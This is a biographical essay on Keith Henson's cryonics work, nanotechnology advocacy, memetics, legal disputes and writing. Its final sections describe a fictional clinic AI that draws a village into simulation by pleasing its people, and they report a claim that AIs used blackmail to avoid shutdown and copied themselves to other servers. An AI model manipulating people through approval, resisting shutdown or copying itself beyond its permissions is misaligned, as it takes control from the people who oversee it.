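The second step is ordinary chemistry, since reactions almost stop at that temperature. Scientists can test the third step now by preserving animal brains and examining them with an electron microscope. They can test part of the first by training an animal, preserving it, reviving it and checking what it remembers. The fifth depends on money and institutions. Asterisk's *Brain Freeze* reports that patients commonly pay through life insurance, and that Alcor relies on the interest to cover refrigeration indefinitely.

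The fourth step is the only one nobody can test. It requires what Drexler called a replicating assembler, a microscopic programmable device that could build almost anything out of atoms, including copies of itself. Henson estimated its speed from bacteria, which can double in 20 minutes. Even if planning and transport made everything 10,000 times slower, industry would double every 139 days. He left readers to calculate how many doublings would turn their pocket change into the world's annual output, which he put at about $100 trillion. Starting from one dollar, it would take 47 doublings, or 18 years. The existence of bacteria proves that small self-copying machines are possible, but not that engineers can design one that builds to order.

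Reason's *Weird Science* (1991) granted that cell-repair robots could repair cells, but asked where the robots would come from. Henson's answer was thin. He expected hobbyists to design molecular machines on personal computers, then work out a chain of steps from existing chemistry to the finished design. He thought building the machines would then take a few years at most. In his June 1993 column in Alcor's magazine, *Cryonics*, he expected assemblers in two to five decades, or between 2013 and 2043.

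Thomas Donaldson, another cryonicist, complained in the same issue that Henson's phrase "when nanotechnology comes" was theological rather than scientific. Donaldson thought repair would come from biology, an approach that promised less but that people could start work on immediately. Researchers could already insert genes into animals, there were signs that embryonic nerve tissue recovers from some freezing damage by itself, and salamanders can repair their own nervous systems.

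### From space colonies to nanotechnology

Drexler's early audience came largely from the space movement. As a student he had helped O'Neill build a prototype mass driver, according to the magazine Distillations, and Reason's *Premature Prophets* lists him as a board member of the L5 Society. His 1986 book *Engines of Creation* introduced nanotechnology to the public. The same year he and Chris Peterson, who had lobbied with him against the Moon Treaty, started the Foresight Institute to promote nanotechnology. Reason's *The Conquest of the Future* says they deliberately placed it near Silicon Valley, where its early supporters included the software entrepreneurs Mitch Kapor and John Walker. Ralph Merkle, a researcher at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory, simulated molecular bearings and gears and became the main technical advocate of cryonics.

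Henson began thinking about nanotechnology earlier than most of them. By his own account, he had been considering its consequences for about five years by 1987, so he started well before the book came out. He found it painful at first because he no longer believed that many people would get into space by conventional means. His mood changed when he came to think that assemblers would make individuals rich enough to pay their own way.

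His main contribution was to present the idea to space enthusiasts, and apply it on an extreme scale, in a column for a National Space Society newsletter. One problem he addressed was the Sun's gradual brightening. The chemist James Lovelock had calculated that Earth would lose its ability to compensate for this within 50 to 100 million years. Henson proposed hanging solar sails ahead of Earth in its orbit, so that their gravity would gradually pull the planet outward. This would take about 100 million years, so he wrote that people should start right away.

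He also suggested moving stars with sails that would cover half the sky around a star and reflect its light, so that all of it left on the other side and pushed the star along. Henson thought the final speed would be much greater than the 80 km per second at which he believed our galaxy and Andromeda were approaching each other, and that a young star like the Sun could cross to another galaxy before it burned out. This looks too optimistic. The Sun will turn roughly 0.07 percent of its mass into light over its normal life, and because the light would spread over half the sky, only half its momentum would push the star. That would speed the star up by about 100 km per second, and a star in the Sun's position would need several times that to escape the galaxy.

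The best-known of these schemes is the Far Edge Party. Visiting every star in the galaxy in turn would take so long that many would burn out first. Henson therefore wanted to send 100 ships, each carrying 1,000 people, and have every ship copy itself and its crew at each stop. After about 30 stops the ships would have seen 100 billion stars, and the last generation of some 50 billion ships, with 50 trillion people aboard, would meet on the far side of the galaxy to merge memories. At half the speed of light the crossing would take 200,000 years. The arithmetic is right, but whether a copied person is the same person is a harder problem, and Henson said he wanted to see more serious discussion of it. He thought it might be best to split the original's material equally between the two copies, so that neither had a better claim to be the original.

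Ed Regis, a philosophy professor turned science writer, described this circle from outside in *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition* (1990). He interviewed nearly everyone in it and met Henson at home in San Jose. Henson (1992), in *Cryonics background material available*, reposted an interview with Regis and two reviews from Alcor's magazine. One review suggested that a better title would mention "Gadfly Keith Henson's Guided Tour", because he appears throughout, founding the L5 Society, lecturing on nanotechnology, and helping Alcor in its legal troubles. The reviewers were his colleagues, but The New Atlantis, a magazine critical of such futurism, gives him a similar role and calls him an "impresario".

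Regis included ideas that sounded absurd as long as they broke no known law of nature, a low bar because it ignores cost and time. His subjects talked of nanotechnology arriving in ten to thirty years, but he did not expect it within fifty. According to Regis, Henson decided to sign up for cryonics partly because it would be "really stupid to be one of the last people to die." Regis had not signed up himself and blamed the paperwork.

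### The Dora Kent dispute

Henson became much more active in Alcor after its worst legal crisis. On December 11, 1987, Dora Kent, the 83-year-old mother of the cryonics promoter Saul Kent, died at Alcor's building in Riverside, and the staff removed and froze her head. The county coroner examined the rest of the body and at first ruled the death natural, but changed the ruling to homicide in January.

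According to Alcor's *Dora Kent*, the coroner argued that she must have received barbiturates while alive, because the drugs had spread through her body and begun to break down. Alcor replied that its team gave them after legal death and then kept her blood moving with chest compressions and a heart-lung machine, which would also let the body process the drugs. If so, the finding is consistent with both accounts. The coroner's office told reporters that she was dead before the decapitation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Investigators Believe Woman Was Dead Before Decapitation*, but it had not established how she died.

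The coroner wanted Kent's head for an autopsy, and Alcor refused to give it up. Deputies detained and released several members, then returned on January 12 with a SWAT team, according to Alcor's own account in Cryonics (1988). Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, gave a legal declaration supporting Alcor's successful attempt to block the autopsy. In November the coroner agreed not to thaw Kent or disturb the eight other patients, although the Los Angeles Times' *Probe of Woman’s Death Goes Forward* (1988) noted that the criminal investigation continued. The homicide allegation was over by the end of 1990, and prosecutors never filed charges. A separate state inquiry into Kent's physician lasted until December 1991 and cost Alcor more than $40,000.

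A month later Henson was elected to Alcor's board. Cryonics (1992), announcing the election, credited him with four years of help on legal and bureaucratic problems and said he had probably recruited more members than anyone else. Alcor then had 302 members with full arrangements and 20 patients in storage. Henson also persuaded Timothy Leary to join, though Leary later dropped his membership. Henson's column, "Future Tech", had been running in the magazine since at least November 1990.

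### The procedure: patient A-1312

Alcor's chief surgeon, Jerry Leaf, died in 1991, and Alcor froze him. Mike Darwin, its other most experienced member, resigned at the end of the year. Henson had no medical training, but he learned to help with the surgery that connects a patient to a heart-lung machine. Some biographies credit him with putting several patients on bypass, but the two detailed reports from this period describe him assisting Darwin and then Tanya Jones, who took over as team leader. Cryonics Archive's *Neurosuspension of Patient A-1260* includes carpentry among his duties in a third case.

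*The Transport of Patient A-1312* (Henson, 1992) describes Darwin's last case before he left Alcor. The patient, a well-known figure in Silicon Valley, was dying of stomach cancer in a San Francisco hospital that refused to let Alcor start work on its premises. The team moved him home and waited. The procedure began after a nurse pronounced him dead at 5:03 p.m. on December 12, 1991.

About two minutes after he was pronounced dead, a machine began compressing his chest while the team packed him in ice water and injected drugs to limit damage from lack of oxygen. This stage is meant to keep the brain supplied with oxygen while it cools. The machine's plunger kept sliding out of place, and its hose blew off. The team member giving the drugs forgot some of the later doses.

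To connect the patient to a heart-lung machine, Darwin and Henson cut into the groin to reach the large artery and vein. Swelling had buried the vessels more than two inches deep, and they gave up on the first side. Henson accidentally pulled the tube out of the artery, which can drain a patient's blood in about a minute. They got the patient onto the machine after an hour and 45 minutes, which Henson called far too long. The patient's arterial blood was then at 23.2°C, and the machine began cooling it directly, which works much faster than ice on the skin.

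At about 12°C, they replaced his blood with Viaspan, a solution hospitals use to preserve organs for transplant. This cooled him to 4.1°C, slightly warmer than they wanted. The ambulance then drove through the night to Riverside in thick fog, with the pump running slowly for most of the way.

A surgeon there opened the chest and connected the heart to a circuit that gradually added glycerol, which replaces some of the water in tissue so that less ice forms. The glycerol concentration reached 4.5 molar, and X-rays showed that the brain had shrunk by at least 4 mm. The team then removed the head, because the patient had chosen to have only the head stored.

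The last step in cryopreservation is slow cooling, first with dry ice and then to the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Henson helped build the automatic system that controlled this cooling for patient A-1399, who died in April 1993. The cooling finished two weeks after the patient's death.

A-1399 was the first full case Alcor handled without Leaf or Darwin, and its report allows a comparison.

| | A-1312 (December 1991) | A-1399 (April 1993) |
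|---|---|---|
| Pronouncement to chest compressions | about 2 minutes | more than 12 minutes |
| Pronouncement to bypass | about 1 hour 45 minutes | about 2 hours 30 minutes |
| Final glycerol concentration | 4.5 molar | 7.9 molar |
| Brain shrinkage | at least 4 mm | nearly 25 mm |

The second patient had the worse start because the hospital allowed only ice until he was out of the building, but he reached the highest glycerol level Alcor had achieved. Jones calculated that only 14 percent of the water in the patient's brain would freeze, but nobody measured the ice. The team knew the glycerol concentration in his blood vessels and took spinal cord samples to estimate how much had reached the tissue. Shrinkage shows that water left the brain, but not that glycerol spread evenly through it, so it is harder to interpret than both reports suggest.

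Henson is unusually frank about mistakes in his report. Records like these are good evidence of how quickly a team cooled the patient and how well the fluids flowed, but they can't show whether the connections between brain cells survived, because the brain went into storage unexamined. They are even less able to show that anyone will revive the patient.

### Damage and evidence

The main scientific objection is that the procedure does too much harm even when everything goes right. Ice tears tissue, the chemicals that prevent ice are toxic at high concentrations, and large organs crack as they cool. If this damage is as bad as critics believe, an extra half hour in surgery would make little difference to the outcome.

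Cryonicists accept that the damage is real and far beyond what present medicine can repair. Merkle (1994) argues that a person is finally dead only when the brain has lost so much structure that no technology could infer the memories it held, which he calls information-theoretic death. By that standard, a person whose cells are dead and cracked can still be recoverable. The definition is reasonable and explains why the damage might not be fatal, but it doesn't settle the question, because nobody can yet say how much structure the brain can lose before those memories are gone.

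In *Will Cryonics Work?*, Merkle puts the chance of success at 85 percent or higher. To reach that figure, he assumes most of what skeptics doubt: that the preservation is good, that the future does not go badly, and that molecular nanotechnology arrives more or less as expected.

The experiments he cites are more useful. They mostly involve vitrification, in which enough antifreeze makes tissue set like glass instead of forming ice. Simple animals have kept a memory through it. Surgeons have also vitrified, rewarmed and transplanted a rabbit kidney, which is the strongest result for organs because the kidney had to work again. Other studies found that fine brain structure looked well preserved under a microscope after vitrification. That is an easier test, but it is the one the repair argument relies on.

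In *Chemical Brain Preservation and Human Suspended Animation*, published in Alcor's magazine, de Wolf (2013) argued against chemical fixation, which locks tissue in place much as formaldehyde does. The method might seem good enough if only structure matters, but fixed tissue can never show signs of life without very advanced repair, so researchers get no feedback on whether their methods are improving. With cryopreservation, they can at least check how far into the process tissue stays viable. Donaldson had made a similar complaint twenty years earlier, that cryonicists should improve what they could test.

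The vitrification results are also weak evidence about the people Henson worked on. Full vitrification with glycerol requires a concentration of about 9.3 molar. A-1399 came fairly close, but A-1312 reached less than half of that, so a good deal of ice must have formed in his brain.

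## Essays, mailing lists and views on artificial intelligence

Henson did most of his writing for small audiences who could reply. He began in L5 News and moved on to Usenet, a worldwide system of public discussion groups older than the web. He also wrote for the mailing list of the Extropians, a transhumanist movement that formed in the late 1980s. (Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind.) He was still posting to that list, now called ExI-chat, in November 2025. In early 2015 he started *Power Satellite Economics*, an offshoot of a list that the writer Howard Bloom used. It had 1,299 conversations by March 2026. These posts are good evidence of what he thought and when, and many appear alongside other people's objections.

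### Memes and the space movement

The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in 1976, and Henson first applied it to people he knew. His essay "Memes, L5 and the Religion of the Space Colonies" appeared in L5 News in September 1985, and a sequel followed in June 1986. He returned to the subject in *Postmortem on L5* (Henson, 1989). Henson said the National Space Society's new magazine had turned it down as "too spicy". Henry Spencer, a regular on the Usenet group sci.space, posted it there instead, adding that he did not necessarily agree with all of it.

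The essay describes O'Neill's plan as an infectious idea that Henson eagerly took up. Dan Jones brought him the *Physics Today* article within hours of the issue reaching Tucson, which reconciles the two accounts of how he first heard of the plan. Henson thought the idea spread because believers hoped to go into space themselves, and because power satellites gave it an economic purpose. He also thought gloomy forecasts about the world running out of resources made people want a hopeful alternative.

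Henson called the society's shift from space colonies to a space station a "meme switch". More people liked the new goal, but few would work hard for it, and it left the society competing with the National Space Institute for the same supporters. He thought a merger or the end of one group was then almost inevitable.

This is plausible, but most of it can be explained without a theory of memes. People work harder for something they hope to do themselves, as O'Neill had already pointed out. Membership also roughly tripled after the switch. Henson attributed the growth to publicity from the Moon Treaty fight and said that dedication had fallen, though nobody had measured it. He admitted that "memetics is far from an exact science" and could only guess that worry about the greenhouse effect would revive interest in power satellites. He also wondered whether space advocates should terrify the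 public about warming and offer the satellites once people had panicked.

### How he thought memes worked

Henson set out the general theory of memes in two 1987 articles, one in the science fiction magazine *Analog* and the other in *Whole Earth Review*. He wrote a third essay, *Memes, Meta-Memes and Politics* (Henson, 1988), for readers of *Reason*. An idea is a meme only if it spreads beyond the person who first had it. Most memes, such as how to make shoes, are useful, so the puzzle is why people also pass on ideas that hurt them.

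Henson explained how a meme takes hold using the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's theory that a mind consists of many simple "agents", none of them conscious by itself. In Henson's account, a meme works like a recipe for building new agents. For example, a person has acquired a superstition about ladders once they have agents that change how they walk near one.

Henson thought that one inborn agent, the "inference engine", looks for causes and also judges whether new ideas are plausible. His evidence was an experiment by the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga on a patient whose brain halves had been surgically disconnected. The left half saw a chicken claw and the right half saw a snow scene. When asked to choose matching cards, the patient pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. Gazzaniga asked why, and the patient answered at once that you need a shovel to clean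 out the chicken shed, although the left half, which controls speech, had not seen the snow.

Henson concluded that this part of the mind will find a cause whether or not one exists, and that this leaves people open to bad ideas. The experiment supports the first claim but shows much less about how people with intact brains come to accept what others tell them.

His favorite example of a meme was a prank at the University of Arizona. In 1960 the registration forms asked students for their religion, and Henson expected the university to pass the answers to local churches. He wrote "MYOB", for "mind your own business", and the next semester "Druid". Friends copied him, and soon there were Reformed Druids, Latter-Day Druids, and Zen Druids, who worshiped trees that might not be there. Informants in the administration told him that about 20 percent of students claimed to be Druids at the peak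 in the late 1960s.

According to the Lifeboat Foundation's friendly biography, *H. Keith Henson*, the prank forced the university to drop the question. Henson said that some clever administrators ended the joke by dropping the question for four years. He compared the prank's spread to an epidemic that grows exponentially and then survives only among newcomers. He may be right, but he had no yearly counts and was relying on his impression.

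He took his lethal example from Jim Jones, whose followers died together in Guyana in 1978. Henson argued that Jones and his followers kept passing ideas back and forth with little correction from outside, so the ideas grew stranger until survival hardly mattered to them. In 1985 he had coined the word "memeoid" for a person so taken over by a meme that "their own survival becomes inconsequential". Dawkins quoted the definition with approval in the second edition of *The Selfish Gene*. ("Memetics" itself came from Arel Lucas, Henson's wife and frequent co-author, according to the writer Douglas Hofstadter.)

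Henson also described "meta-memes", such as logic, the scientific method and tolerance, which people use to judge other memes. Tolerance is puzzling because an idea that allows rivals ought to lose to one that does not. He suggested that trade explains it, since merchants have to put up with foreigners who bring goods they want. This is one of the few claims in the essay that could be tested, and he proposed rating many societies on trade and tolerance to see whether the two go together.

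The main weakness of memetics is that its reasoning is circular, as Henson himself noted. Memes that spread well become common, but the usual evidence that a meme spreads well is that it is common. Critics add that nobody can say where one meme stops and the next begins, whereas a gene has a physical sequence. The anthropologist Dan Sperber objected that people seldom copy ideas exactly but rebuild them from hints and what they already know, so two people can hold similar beliefs without much copying. The *Journal of Memetics* closed in 2005. Henson had hoped memetics would change how people saw politics, as germ theory changed how doctors saw epidemics, but it has had nowhere near that effect.

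### Cults and the reward of attention

Henson asked what in human evolution had left people open to harmful ideas. On December 27, 1996, a member of the Extropians mailing list posted his essay there and asked for criticism. In *MEMETICS* (Henson, 1996), he argued that attention from others once signaled rising status, which led to more children, and that the brain therefore rewards attention with pleasurable chemicals. In his account, a successful cult gets its members to give one another intense attention, which triggers the reward without the reproductive advantage that once came with it. His examples were "love bombing" in the Unification Church, where members shower newcomers with affection, and auditing, Scientology's one-to-one counseling.

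The finished paper, *Sex, Drugs, and Cults*, appeared in 2002 in *Human Nature Review*, an online journal. Henson later told Slashdot readers that he had wanted to know why some people respond to a cult's attention like drug addicts, even abandoning their children.

Robin Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University, replied to the 1996 post within two days. Hanson (1996) thought this was the only idea in it with real content, but asked why more institutions don't exploit attention if it works so well. Perhaps many do. The programmer Eric Raymond credited an early draft of Henson's work as an influence on his theory that people write free software for the esteem of their peers. But if so, the theory is less useful for explaining cults, because it also has to explain why the same reward ruins some people and makes others productive.

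### The Scientology dispute

Henson joined a long-running fight over the Usenet group alt.religion.scientology, which a Scientology lawyer had tried to shut down. In 1996 he posted two pages from confidential Scientology texts, known as NOTs, to the group. He said the pages gave instructions for treating physical illness, contrary to a 1971 federal ruling, and called this medical fraud. The Religious Technology Center, the Scientology organization that holds its trademarks, sued him for copyright infringement. Henson defended himself and lost. The court ordered him to pay $75,000, and he declared bankruptcy. The judgment concerned the copying and did not decide his claim of fraud.

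He then picketed a Scientology film studio in Riverside County, California. Prosecutors charged him with making criminal threats, attempting to make them, and using threats to interfere with other people's constitutional right to religious freedom. In 2001 the jury convicted him of the interference charge, a misdemeanor that carried six months in jail, and could not agree on the other two. A CNET report quoted in Mindplex's *Garbage In, Garbage Out — or Garbage In, Fuel Out?* (2025) traced the conviction to the picketing and to a Usenet post that joked about a "Tom Cruise" missile. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an online civil liberties group, called the trial unfair. The county's lead investigator had said he saw no direct threat of violence in any of the posts. Henson's defenders also complained that a judge had stopped him from arguing fair use, but that objection applies more to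 the copyright case than to the threats.

Henson said his life would be in danger in prison. He went to Canada, applied for political asylum, and lived for three years in Brantford, Ontario. Canada rejected his application and in 2005 ordered him to report for deportation. He returned to the United States on his own and lived in Prescott, Arizona, until the authorities there arrested him in early 2007. He got out on bond, went back to jail in May, and served time in Riverside until early September.

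### Worsening prospects and war

Henson used the same kind of evolutionary argument to explain war. He believed that when a tribe's prospects got worse, usually because its population had outgrown its food supply, hostile ideas about the neighbors spread more easily. In *Evolutionary origin of wars*, a 2004 post to a mailing list about superhuman AI, he added that groups that start wars are often deluded about their chances, even when outnumbered. He thought evolution could favor such delusions because the winners usually killed the losing men but took the women, so a dead warrior's genes could survive in his daughters and sisters.

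This relies on inclusive fitness, the biologist William Hamilton's rule for counting copies of a gene in relatives as well as in direct descendants. One way to write the argument down is to let *W* be the share of a warrior's gene copies that survives a victory, *L* the share that survives a defeat, and *S* the share that survives if the tribe stays home and goes hungry. If *p* is the chance of winning, fighting is the better bet when

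*pW* + (1 − *p*)*L* > *S*, or *p* > (*S* − *L*)/(*W* − *L*).

With made-up values of *W* = 1 and *S* = 0.5, a tribe that would lose everything in defeat needs better than even odds of winning. If captured women preserve 0.3 of the copies, a 29 percent chance is enough. The result depends heavily on how bad the hunger is and how often winners spared the women, and nobody knows either well.

Henson published the full theory in *Mankind Quarterly* in 2006 and returned to it in a 2025 paper. The journal is notorious for articles claiming racial differences in intelligence, and many scholars regard it as an outlet for scientific racism. Henson's theory concerned an instinct he attributed to humans in general, but its publication there is little evidence that specialists found it sound.

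In *Support for an EP model of war* (Henson, 2006), Henson sought support for his theory in radiocarbon dates from the Pacific island of Rapa, where people moved to fortified sites inland about 300 years after the first settlers arrived. The archaeologist Douglas Kennett explained that related families had got along until the population grew and they began to compete. This fits Henson's theory, but it also fits any other theory in which crowding leads to fighting. The ruins would look the same if people had calmly reasoned that they needed forts. Henson acknowledged that the research did not discuss the evolved psychology he was proposing.

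Other evolutionary psychologists share part of his view. ProSocial World (2012) reasoned that any adaptation for war must be a conditional response to circumstances, and Henson's theory specifies the circumstance. Tooby and Cosmides (1988), in *The Evolution of War and its Cognitive Foundations*, argued that fighting in coalitions evolved because it won resources that helped the fighters reproduce. They also noted that far fewer species do it than one would expect from their social conditions. This is a problem for Henson's theory because hunger is common among animals and war is rare, so hard times alone can't produce war. Many anthropologists reject the evolutionary approach altogether and follow Margaret Mead, who called war a cultural invention.

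Henson also treated Stockholm syndrome, in which hostages grow attached to their captors, as a trait that evolved because it helped captives survive tribal raids. As with his other evolutionary explanations, a plausible benefit isn't enough to show that the trait evolved for that reason, because people can imagine one for almost any behavior. Stronger support would include evidence that the trait is inherited or a prediction that rival explanations don't make.

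### *The Clinic Seed*

While avoiding arrest, Henson began a novel set after the arrival of superhuman AI. Henson (2007) imagined a similar future in *The Clinic Seed*, a story published in a transhumanist journal. In the story, a foundation gives away medical clinics that use molecular nanotechnology and grow from seeds. By the end of 2042 its workers have planted almost a million in Africa, one for every 350 people. The elders of a West African village trade a fetish for theirs. The clinic's AI, Suskulan, appears as a translucent old man and introduces himself as a medical spirit.

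Suskulan's first patient is a five-year-old boy with a painful tumor caused by a parasitic worm. Suskulan has already used the boy's DNA to simulate how he should have grown, so he treats the boy by comparing him with the simulation and removing the differences. The repair machines give off heat, so the clinic temporarily replaces the boy's blood with a solution just above freezing, much as Henson had helped do for dead patients at Alcor. Within five months Suskulan has treated everyone in the village and made the oldest people slightly younger.

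An upgrade then lets him run a human mind outside the brain. When someone shoots Zaba, a 12-year-old girl, through the spine, machines map her brain and keep her conscious in fast computers while they repair her cold body. The nine days of repairs feel like 90 to her. She asks to learn to read, and Suskulan warns her that this will change her and the village in ways they may not like. He teaches her English in 15 subjective days and the basics of nanotechnology in 60. When she asks to take the connection home, he thinks, "There is nothing so addictive," and lets her have it. Within a month the other children have it too, some after complaining of belly pain to get into the clinic.

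By December 2045 few people still live in their physical bodies. A few months later the last family moves into the simulation for good. Some elders have simulated palaces with dozens of servants. Suskulan keeps the empty village swept. He asks the elders, who still own it, whether a leopard may sleep in one of the houses. They agree, provided he chases it off whenever they visit, and the leopard lives there for the rest of its life.

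### What an AI should want

On November 21, 2025, Henson told two Extropian lists that he had given this AI a few human motives, mainly a desire for the good opinion of humans and other AIs, and asked, "Any thoughts on how it could go wrong?" His own story suggests an answer, since Suskulan wants his patients to think well of him and empties the village by giving them what they ask for. The approval that Henson deliberately made the machine want is close to the reward he thought cults exploited.

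Along with the question, Henson forwarded a new essay by his old co-author, *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025). Evolution selected whole animals that stayed alive long enough to reproduce, so survival underlies everything else they do. Developers select an AI's parameters for doing tasks well, not for the system's own survival. Drexler concluded that even a very intelligent system need not have goals of its own. He compared AI development to breeding dogs and cattle, and worried most about systems that become extremely good at pleasing people while weakening those people's judgment and independence. He argued that social media already does some of this by optimizing for engagement and producing addiction and polarization.

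John Clark, from the power satellite discussions, replied that he was surprised Drexler was still making this argument. He wrote that AIs had already resorted to blackmail to avoid being turned off and had copied themselves to other servers, and that any intelligent machine would see that it can achieve nothing while it is off. Drexler partly allows for this in his essay. He writes that language models can learn self-preservation from human writing, and that some kinds of training or commercial pressure could also produce it, but he considers these risks avoidable through better design. Even so, Clark's examples are a good reason not to assume that an AI lacks such motives just because nobody intended it to have them.

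Henson's villagers lose control through changes that one or another of them asked for. They therefore have no reason to resist or to want an off switch, as they would if the AI's aims conflicted with theirs. By the end, turning Suskulan off would also turn off everyone living inside him. The elders own the clinic and can leave it, but they depend on it completely. Their consent is also weaker than the story's gentle tone suggests, since children took up the connection first, some without their parents' knowledge.

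Whether this is a disaster depends partly on whether the uploaded villagers are still the same people. Henson makes it easier to believe they are by having Zaba's consciousness return to her brain without a break. The story illustrates how an AI could end ordinary human life without meaning any harm, but it isn't evidence that this is likely, because Henson could give the technology whatever powers the plot needed.

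### Uploading and the future of space travel

The idea of uploading also changed his mind about space colonies. In a 2015 Slashdot interview, Geoffrey Landis asked what people had learned since O'Neill's plans of the 1970s. Henson replied that the most important lesson might be that few humans would leave Earth, because they would leave reality instead. But he had not given up on the older idea, and imagined perhaps 10,000 people working in high orbit.

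Henson also wrote an essay in 2012 on the physical limits to transhumanism, including the speed of light, which could keep uploaded people close to home. To someone thinking a million times faster than normal, a radio signal to the Moon, which takes 1.3 seconds, would seem to take about 15 days. Anyone who went there could no longer take part in conversations on Earth. In Henson's fiction, Zaba's mind runs ten times faster than normal, and Suskulan could have run it faster still.

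By 2025 he doubted that even ordinary engineering projects would be finished in time to matter. In *Making synthetic fuel from trash and intermittent renewable energy* (Henson, 2025), he wondered whether anyone could build his syngas plants before existing technology became obsolete. He thought nanotechnology would probably make it possible for a machine to produce fuel at home. That April, a member of Power Satellite Economics reported on the Senate hearing of Jared Isaacman, the nominee to run NASA, and concluded that the agency could pursue the Moon and Mars at the same time. Henson replied that it probably made little difference because, given the usual delays and the rapid advances in AI, he doubted either could be finished before both were obsolete.

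He gave no date, so it would be hard to prove him wrong. The doubt also applies to his own work, since he had allowed five years for a syngas plant to repay its cost and his power satellites would take longer.
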